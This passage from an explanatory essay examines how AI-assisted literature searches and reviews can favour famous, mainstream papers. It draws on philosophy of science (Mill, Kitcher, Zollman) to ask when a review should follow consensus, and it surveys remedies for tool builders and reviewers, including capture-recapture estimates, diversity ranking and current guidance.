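Papers can also become more alike without their references showing it. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 papers with samples of work from the preceding five years. The share of text that closely resembled the earlier work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. One paper cited the other in only about 5% of the matching pairs. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models can't have started it, though they may have added to it.

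### How users can broaden with a biased model

The audits and the study by Kusumegi and colleagues use different baselines. An audit compares a model's references with the ones people chose for the same paper, or for the same sentence in the masked-citation test by Liu and colleagues. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors' references with the same authors' earlier ones. A model can therefore favour famous papers more than its users do and still shift their citations toward less famous papers, if they already know most of the famous ones it suggests.

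Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author has 40 references, 24 of them to famous papers. A model suggests 20 more papers, 16 of them famous. A specialist already knows 14 of those 16 and has either cited them or decided not to, so she adds only the two unfamiliar famous papers and the four less-known ones. A newcomer with the same list knows only four of the famous suggestions and adds the rest.

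| | Famous papers | Less-known papers | Share famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Model's suggestions | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Specialist's new list | 26 | 20 | 57% |
| Newcomer's new list | 36 | 20 | 64% |

The same biased model could broaden a specialist's reference list and narrow a newcomer's. This would fit the results for both established authors and papers with invented references, although neither study observed how authors chose among a model's suggestions.

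In many cases the model may not have been biased towards famous papers. Tools that search the literature tend to cite much less famous papers than human authors do, and Bing's chatbot was a search tool. Other adopters may have used AI only to edit their prose, in which case something else changed their references.

In Kusumegi and colleagues' arXiv data, AI-assisted papers cited slightly more famous work than other papers from the same field and month. But when the researchers compared papers by the same author, this difference disappeared or slightly reversed. It seems the arXiv authors who used AI already tended to cite more famous work.

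A field's citations can become more concentrated even as each author's reference list broadens. Suppose ten authors each cite 20 papers that none of the others cite, and then all ten add the same five obscure papers at a model's suggestion. Each author now cites a wider range of work, but those five papers receive 50 of the 250 citations, or 20%. Before, no five papers had more than 2.5%. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the average age, format and fame of each author's references, so they would have recorded this as broadening. Alemohammad and colleagues did track how citations accumulate across many papers, but in simulated rounds with no human authors to reject the models' choices.

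## When should a review follow the mainstream?

A review that cites mostly famous papers and consensus positions may give readers what they need, depending on their question. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe mainly needs the consensus, but someone looking for a neglected theory to test mainly needs work outside it.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement among researchers is strong evidence if they are competent and reached their conclusions independently. Suppose ten laboratories test a claim, each with a 70% chance of getting the right answer. Eight find that it is true and two that it is false. Each supporting result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3, and each opposing result divides them by 7/3. If the odds started even, they become (7/3)^(8 − 2), or about 161 to 1, so a review could reasonably give the two dissenting results little space.

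Now suppose the eight laboratories all analysed the same data in the same way. Together they count as one result, so the odds that the claim is true are (7/3)^(1 − 2), or 3 to 7, and the claim is probably false, although the number of papers on each side is the same in both cases.

Lack of independence seems to matter in practice. According to *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), published claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to replicate when they came from centralised research communities, whose experiments were not independent.

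Deference also makes sense because most ideas that a field has tested and rejected are probably wrong. No good count exists of how many later succeed, but a question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* recounts that several large studies, including a Danish study of 657,461 children, then found no link. Meanwhile, media coverage amplified the controversy, and UK vaccination rates fell sharply.

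A review that gave Wakefield's paper and the Danish study a paragraph each could describe both accurately and still mislead its readers. Encyclopedia editors try to prevent this with a rule called due weight, under which each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and the views of tiny minorities usually get none. An article about the Earth need not mention the belief that it is flat, though an article about that belief can describe it at length, as long as it makes clear that scientists reject it.

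This rule suits an encyclopedia better than it suits some reviews. An encyclopedia summarises accepted knowledge, so the rule excludes a theory that almost nobody believes, even if its supporter can prove it. But other researchers may first hear of the proof in a literature review.

### Why hear the other side?

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four reasons for hearing unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it, and may eventually forget what it means.

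Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved, and he thought this was mostly good. But he argued that people can rely on an opinion only if its critics have had every opportunity to refute it. A review that omits the critics therefore weakens the case for the consensus, because readers can't tell whether the critics failed to refute it or never had the chance.

Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to say for the wrong side. On other subjects, he wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, not from teachers who also refute them. For a review, this means reading and citing the dissenters' own papers. A model that learned about a dissenting theory mainly from its critics will fall short of this standard even if it mentions the theory.

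Mill's argument applies only partly to reviews, because he was writing mostly about governments and public opinion silencing people, whereas a paper that a review omits is still available elsewhere. Any short review has to omit most papers, and Mill gives no rule for choosing among many dissenters. His warning about the "quiet suppression" of half the truth is more relevant, since readers of a one-sided review may not realise there is another side.

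The philosopher Helen Longino argues that researchers who share an assumption often fail to notice it, so they need criticism from people who do not share it. On her account, a community's agreement deserves more trust if critics have somewhere to publish and the community responds to what they say. A critic who exposes an assumption behind the whole literature therefore has a stronger claim to space in a review than one who only rejects the literature's conclusion.

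Such critics may also be easy to overlook. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), a paper on how to organise a large astronomy project, suggests that including marginalised groups can help a community continue pursuing several approaches. It also cites evidence that members of these groups often receive less credit for joint work. A review that selected papers by their authors' standing would tend to miss these members' contributions.

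### Dividing the work

A theory can deserve attention even if everyone agrees that it is probably wrong. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its researchers between two methods of solving the same problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the community has a 0.65 chance of success if everyone uses the favoured method. If some researchers switch to the other method, the favoured method's chance falls to 0.6 and the other has a chance of 0.3. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one method works is

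0.6 + 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.72

The community does better by splitting up, even though each researcher would be right to think that the favoured method is more promising.

The benefit of splitting up depends on how often both methods would work. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that they never both succeed, which would raise the total to 0.9. If the second method works only when the first does, the total is 0.6, and splitting up does harm. Splitting up is worthwhile as long as the chance that both succeed is below 0.25. An unpopular method is therefore most valuable when it could succeed where the popular one fails, and a slight variation on the popular method adds much less.

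Kitcher also worked out how many people should use each method. In one version of his model, n researchers give a method a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance it could ever reach and k is how quickly extra people help. With N researchers in total, the best number for the favoured method is

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

For example, let p₁ be 0.4, p₂ be 0.2 and k be 0.2. In a community of 20, about 12 people should use the favoured method and eight the other. This gives a 52% chance of success, compared with 39% if all 20 use the favoured method. But in a community of three, everyone should use the favoured method. The case for unpopular methods is stronger in large fields, where one more person on the popular method adds little.

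Researchers may divide themselves between methods without anyone directing them. Kitcher's point is that if they are competing for a prize, each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so some will move to the less crowded method. But nobody can switch to a method they have never heard of, so if researchers depend on reviews that leave out the unpopular method, competition for the prize can't correct the imbalance.

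Kitcher's historical examples include both a success and a failure. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to rule out continental drift, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on it, and the theory later prevailed. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, after almost every other chemist had given it up. The phlogiston theory was wrong, but Kitcher thinks it was still useful that someone gave it every chance.

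The model's exact numbers deserve little trust. Michael Weisberg reports on the research page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the assumptions behind Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens, the behaviour changed qualitatively. Kitcher's model shows that a split can help, but a reviewer can't use it to decide what share of the references a minority theory should get.

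### Communities that settle too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulations to show how a community can agree on the wrong answer even though each member reasons sensibly. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is better or worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug that seems better to her, then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

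If the new drug has an unlucky start and every doctor sees all the results, they may all drop it. They then gather no further evidence about it, so they never discover their mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the bad news spreads more slowly, and some doctors keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

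Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other settings and found that the sparse community's advantage was mostly limited to very hard problems. With ten doctors, each treating 1,000 patients a round, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected community chose the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the sparse one in 100%. But the sparse community took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected one.

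They found stronger support for Zollman's broader conclusion that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning that it should keep more than one option open until it has enough evidence. They also point out that researchers can do this without ignoring one another's data, for example by exploring more or by demanding more evidence before they drop a theory. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that the mechanisms that keep options open can also delay agreement on a successful theory. These findings support telling readers which options the field dropped and how much evidence it had at the time, but they don't justify hiding strong results.

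Social pressure can also make a community settle too early. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), simulated researchers who wanted to match their colleagues were generally less likely to choose the successful option. Agreement reached under such pressure is weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest.

#### The ulcer story

Philosophers often illustrate Zollman's model with the history of stomach ulcers. In the usual account, researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause after a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach. Palmer had used a staining method that was unsuitable for detecting the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

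Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, 2021) searched the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. The case is therefore poor evidence that one widely read study misled everyone, but it is still an example of a field that neglected the right answer for decades.

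Two other researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had already warned about the staining method, and Palmer cited them. This may be the most useful detail for reviewers, because a review that reported only the majority's conclusion would have left out this reason to doubt the evidence behind it.

The consensus was still useful to patients. Until the late 1970s, the most effective and reliable treatment was an operation that reduced stomach acid. A doctor who followed the mainstream in 1960 would have treated patients fairly well, but a researcher looking for the cause would have done better to look outside it.

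### Citation counts are not votes

Even a reviewer who wants to follow the consensus can't find it by counting citations, because many papers may repeat a claim that few of them have tested.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two familiar claims through more than 3,500 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60 and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the figure. At least six documents attributed the 40% figure to a 2014 United Nations report that does not contain it.

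Citing authors also made the figures sound more certain, for example by turning "approximately 70%" into "70%". Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available data and found that irrigation could account for 18 to 50% of crops and 45 to 90% of water withdrawals. A model that reported 40% and 70% would be repeating the literature's figures, with plenty of real references, but it would greatly overstate how much anyone knows.

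Citations can also come from a small group of researchers. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* examined research on whether swimming in chlorinated pools causes childhood asthma and found that five of the six most-cited authors worked in the same group. People who share a belief may also ignore work that challenges it. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 72 studies related to an operation for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but only two cited a paper that questioned whether the operation works.

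A high citation count can even mean that researchers reject a paper. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, examined 1,153 works that cited Wakefield's retracted paper. About 73% cited it negatively and only 8% approvingly, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of the 94 approving works. Yet in April 2019 the paper was the ninth most-cited reference on autism in a major database and the second most-cited on measles vaccines, so a search tool that ranked papers by citations would put it near the top.

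A preference for famous papers can therefore conflict with a preference for the consensus. To judge how strong a consensus is, a reviewer needs to know how many independent datasets support it and whether anyone has seriously tested the alternatives.

### Fitting the selection to the purpose

A clinical guideline should mostly follow the weight of the evidence, because doctors will act on it now. An obscure trial counts as much as a famous one of the same size and quality, so the guideline should include less-known work. Minority opinions need less space, unless they identify a flaw in the trials or a group of patients for whom the usual advice is wrong.

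An **introduction for newcomers** should also concentrate on the mainstream, because its readers need the field's main ideas and vocabulary to understand anything else. A reader with time for ten papers will usually learn more from standard works than from obscure ones. But if the field has a serious rival theory, Mill's argument is a reason to include at least one paper by one of its defenders. Otherwise newcomers may learn the dominant theory without learning why its supporters prefer it to the rival.

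A review meant to support a **search for untested ideas** should favour less-known and minority work. The reader probably knows the famous papers already, and widely read ideas are more likely to have been tested. The review should even include theories that are probably wrong, as long as it gives an honest estimate of their chances. Kitcher's calculation suggests giving priority to ideas that could succeed if the dominant approach fails.

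A **history of a dispute** should include papers for the part they played in it, even if they were wrong. Wakefield's paper belongs in a history of the vaccine controversy, along with its retraction and the studies that refuted it. A history of the chemical revolution has to explain Priestley's reasons as he saw them. Leaving out the losing side would make the winners' arguments hard to follow.

One request can combine several of these purposes. A doctor may want to know how to treat a patient today and which treatments deserve a new trial. A single ranked list of papers is unlikely to answer both questions well.

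### When is a selection a fault?

Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much space a dissenting theory deserves, so a selection that differs from an expert's is not automatically biased. A selection is flawed if it is undisclosed, if it is unrelated to the question, or if everyone gets the same one regardless of what they need.

Disclosure matters because readers can correct for a preference they know about. If a review states that it covers only papers with at least 100 citations, a reader who wants newer or less-known work can look elsewhere. Without that statement, the reader may conclude that no such work exists.

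A reason for leaving out a paper should also be relevant to the user's question. Prestige can be a clue to a paper's quality, but it is a poor guide to whether the paper answers the question. Some reasons have nothing to do with quality or relevance. In the Spanish plume search, for example, one tool missed a publisher's articles because a website was blocked.

Similarity between reviews is a problem even when each review is defensible by itself. If different models share a sensible preference, as they did in the knowledge distillation experiment, readers who consult several tools will keep missing many of the same papers. This is less of a problem for settled facts. Everyone who asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism should get the same answer, although a historian and a parent may need different papers to support it.

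Leaving a theory out of a review can be a judgement or a fault. Someone writing a one-page summary for a minister could reasonably decide to leave out Jørgensen's theory of how food systems change. But in Lahlou and colleagues' test, the AI-assisted search never found the theory, so nobody made that decision, and nothing in the search results showed that anything was missing.

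## What can reviewers and tool builders do about it?

Researchers have tested a few remedies for mainstreaming bias. Strongly instructing models to ignore prestige reduced its influence on their choices. Combining several models' lists recovered many papers that single models had left out, and statistical weighting partly corrected one-sided searches. None of these remedies helps with a paper that no search found. For that problem, the best evidence supports the old practices of following citations and asking people.

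### Following citations and asking people

Following reference lists helped Sahu and colleagues' system find far more of the papers that human authors had cited, and it also works for people searching by hand. Poorolajal, Haghdoost and colleagues (2010), in *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias*, describe a search for studies of how long the hepatitis B vaccine protects people. Reference lists led to 26 of the 34 eligible studies, databases to 21, and conference records and personal contacts to six. Searching only the databases would have missed 13. The contacts and conference records supplied only 24 references, but a quarter of these were eligible, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

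A forward search, which looks up the later papers that cite a given one, can find dissenting papers that reference lists miss because nobody has cited them yet. A dissenting paper will usually cite the theory it disputes. But a founding paper may have thousands of citing papers, and a tool that sorts them by citation count will put the newest critiques last. Neither result above shows how much forward searching would add.

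Asking a colleague would have solved the problem in Lahlou and colleagues' test, since Lahlou already knew the theory that the AI-assisted search missed.

### Choosing the papers before the model writes

The evidence for this remedy comes from one case study. Lahlou and colleagues had Claude and two researchers each pick the 31 most relevant papers from the same 280. Only six papers were on both lists, and the two lists led to very different reviews. A reviewer who settles the list before the model writes at least knows where such a difference comes from.

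The researchers' list included more critical work, but the resulting review listed criticisms of the dominant theory without explaining the theory. The team suspects that the model gives each idea space according to how many papers discuss it. If so, a reviewer needs to include standard accounts as well as critiques, or tell the model how much space each deserves.

The model also left out 11 of the 31 papers it was supposed to use. One researcher spent eight hours finding and adding the missing papers, longer than it would usually take to draft a review from existing notes. Counting how often the draft cites each paper would have revealed the omissions immediately. The count requires no knowledge of the subject, though it wouldn't show whether the draft describes the papers correctly.

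### Starting the search somewhere else

Reviewers can also change where the search begins. These remedies are plausible but seem to be untested.

Lahlou and colleagues picked their first papers by hand, guided by the dominant theory and political economy, and used those papers as examples in their search prompts. A second search could start only from critics and rival theories, and use their terms. A third could use another language, with search terms taken from papers in that language, because translating the English terms may not work, as the Spanish research on e-reading shows.

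But vocabulary is probably not the whole problem. Jørgensen's 2012 paper has "multi-level perspective", the name of the dominant theory, in its title. A keyword search for that phrase would probably have found it, as would a forward search from the theory's founding paper.

A reviewer can also ask the model for the strongest published case against the dominant view. The model should search for this case, because models working from memory often gave only one side even when told to give both. The reviewer should then read the dissenters' own papers and ask how the field has replied to them, since a model that finds no serious objection may make a weak one sound strong.

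### Better prompts, and the expertise they need

Lahlou and colleagues recommend several prompting techniques based on their experience, but they did not test them in controlled comparisons.

- **Give examples** of relevant papers in the search prompt.
- **Ask for specific information**, such as the methods or the stated findings. This produced more complete summaries than general requests did.
- **Try several lengths**, even if the final review must be short, to see what the short version leaves out.
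- **Try several "lenses"**, such as a more critical version and a more mainstream one, to see how much of the review is interpretation.

The advice about length has some support from the knowledge distillation experiment, where a limit on citations brought out the models' preferences.

Using lenses is risky if the reviewer keeps revising the same draft. When Claude suggested changes to a draft and the team asked it to apply them, the draft became far more political than they wanted, and they had to ask for a milder version. Writing each version from scratch, using the same papers, might avoid this drift.

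The team also describes a paradox in which a reviewer needs to know the literature to notice what an AI-written review has left out, but the AI was supposed to save the reviewer from reading it. Their first AI-written review looked competent, and they saw its gaps only because they knew the field. Claude later gave a perceptive account of what its review lacked, including Jørgensen's theory, but only after seeing a version to which the researchers had added the theory.

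The paradox applies less to mechanical checks. Anyone can count citations or check a sample size against the original paper, but noticing that a whole theory is missing takes expertise, or help from someone who has it.

### Estimating how many papers are missing

Reviewers can estimate how many relevant papers exist by running two searches and using a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

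Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers, another finds 50, and 40 are in both. The second search found 40 of the first search's 60 papers, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant papers, the total is

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different papers, so about five are missing.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, point out that this formula gives no indication of its own accuracy. It also estimates that nothing is missing whenever one search finds everything the other did. If the searches find a and b papers, with c in both, their improved estimate of the number missing is

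(a − c + 1)(b − c + 1) / c

In the example, this gives 21 × 11 / 40, or about 5.8, with a standard deviation of 3.4. In a real medical review, two people looked through the same set of about 8,000 papers and found 271 relevant ones between them. The formula estimates that they missed about four.

Those four are papers among the 8,000 that both people overlooked. The estimate doesn't cover papers outside that set. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to tell screeners when they can stop reading. The method performed well in simulations on several datasets, but it too estimates only how many relevant papers remain in the candidate set.

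#### Why the estimate is too low

To estimate ignorance bias, a reviewer has to compare separate searches of the literature itself. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every paper is equally easy to find. Mainstreaming bias violates the second assumption. Suppose the 75 papers in the example all belong to the dominant school, and 25 dissenting papers use terms that neither search included. The searches still find 60 and 50 papers with 40 in common, so the estimate is still 75. But the true total is 100, so the searches missed 30 papers instead of the estimated five.

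The estimate can be badly wrong even if both searches find some of the neglected papers. In this invented example, each search has an 80% chance of finding a well-known paper and a 20% chance of finding a less-known one:

| | Relevant papers | First search | Second search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Less-known | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

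The totals give an estimate of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 papers, although there are 100. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, because 40 × 40 / 32 and 10 × 10 / 2 both equal 50. A reviewer could therefore split the results by citation count, language or theory before using the formula. But the less-known group's overlap of two papers is too small for a reliable estimate, with a standard deviation of about 50 papers by Webster and Kemp's method. Splitting the results also can't reveal a group that neither search found.

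Using more sources helps somewhat. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases*, a review of disease statistics, recommends at least three, because reviewers can't tell from two sources whether they depend on each other. Poorolajal and colleagues used three and estimated that five vaccine studies were missing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 6.2. That interval looks too narrow, because the estimate ranged from three to seven when they allowed for various links between the sources, and two versions of the calculation gave no finite answer.

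Two AI searches are a poor choice of sources if they favour the same papers. A database search, a set of reference lists and a specialist's suggestions are more likely to miss different papers. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

### What tool builders can change

#### Ranking for variety

A search tool can avoid filling its first page with near-identical papers. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998. The tool picks the most relevant paper first, then repeatedly adds the paper d with the highest score:

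score(d) = λ · relevance(d) − (1 − λ) · similarity(d)

Here similarity(d) is the similarity between d and the already chosen paper it most resembles. The setting λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more weight to variety.

Suppose papers A and B make almost the same case for a dominant theory, and paper C defends a rival. The tool picks A first. With λ at 0.7, the scores for second place are:

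| Paper | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.43 |

C comes second, although B is more relevant. If λ were above about 0.83, B would come second.

This method seems untested as a remedy for mainstreaming bias. Similarity scores mostly reflect a paper's topic and vocabulary, not its position, so a paper that criticizes A in A's own terms may look like a near-duplicate and drop down the list, while a paper on a side issue moves up. The method also can't add a paper that the search didn't find.

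#### Disclosing how the tool ranks papers

Builders could state which signals affect the ranking and how heavily, and let users turn off ranking by citation count or venue. They could also list the databases the tool searched and the papers it couldn't open. This information should come from the software's records, because models' explanations of their choices are unreliable. Flemyng and colleagues ask developers to publish how their tools work and what biases they may have, such as those from relying on English-only or open-access-only data. It is unknown whether users would search differently after reading this information.

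#### Testing for less-cited work

The choice of measure can determine which tool looks best. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews in software engineering, describes a test in which models screened 9,695 articles. The model with the highest accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant studies. A different model ranked first on a measure with a heavier penalty for missed studies, and it missed only 5.8%. Accuracy is misleading here because most candidate articles are irrelevant. If only 3% are relevant, a model that rejects every article is 97% accurate.

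Overall recall, the share of relevant papers that a tool finds, can similarly hide a failure to find less-known work. Take two invented tools and 100 relevant papers:

| | Well-cited papers found, of 80 | Less-cited papers found, of 20 | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| Tool Y | 56 | 14 | 70% |

Tool X has higher overall recall than Tool Y but finds only 10% of the less-cited papers, compared with 70% for Tool Y. Builders could report both overall recall and recall for less-cited papers, along with the share of results that are irrelevant, so that a tool can't score well by returning every obscure paper it finds.

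The hard part is compiling a list of relevant papers that doesn't already favour famous ones. An exhaustive search like the one for "Spanish plume" would work, but human reference lists would not. The test should also compare papers of similar age, because otherwise new papers will count as neglected. Measuring whether a tool finds papers that take minority positions requires a separate test, in which experts label the position each paper takes.

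### What current guidance says

The main guidance for systematic reviewers is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis, or RAISE. Cochrane reproduces part of the 2026 version, which allows reviewers to use search agents such as Elicit and Undermind to get an early sense of the literature, but advises that these tools "should not be used as part of any formal evidence retrieval".

The evidence supports that caution. A slide presentation published by the National Academies summarises 18 studies that compared AI searches with search strategies developed by people. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, with a median of 17%. Newer tools may do better, but without a library login even the best one in the Spanish plume test missed most of the articles.

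Kitchenham and colleagues make 51 recommendations but leave out searching, because it depends on search engines and libraries that reviewers don't control. They warn that models summarising a set of papers may favour the most commonly reported results and omit minority opinions. For synthesis and for judging the strength of evidence, they advise reviewers to use AI only to check work that people have done. They also say models may overlook studies in other languages or by authors with non-European names, but that this hasn't been established and should be investigated. Their advice draws partly on experiments and partly on their own experience and reasoning.

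Flemyng and colleagues require review authors to report any AI tool that makes or suggests judgements, what they used it for, and why its use was justified. Authors should also describe any potential biases and how these could affect the review. These disclosures would tell readers, for example, that a tool searched only open-access papers, but not which papers it missed.

Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job* that there is no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform to be "good enough". Cochrane has set its own limits for a trial of AI tools in about 15 review updates. It will drop a screening tool that finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies, or whose results rule out a true rate of 95%. These limits don't distinguish between kinds of study, so a tool that found 95 of 100 eligible studies would pass even if the five it missed were the only ones that disagreed with the rest.
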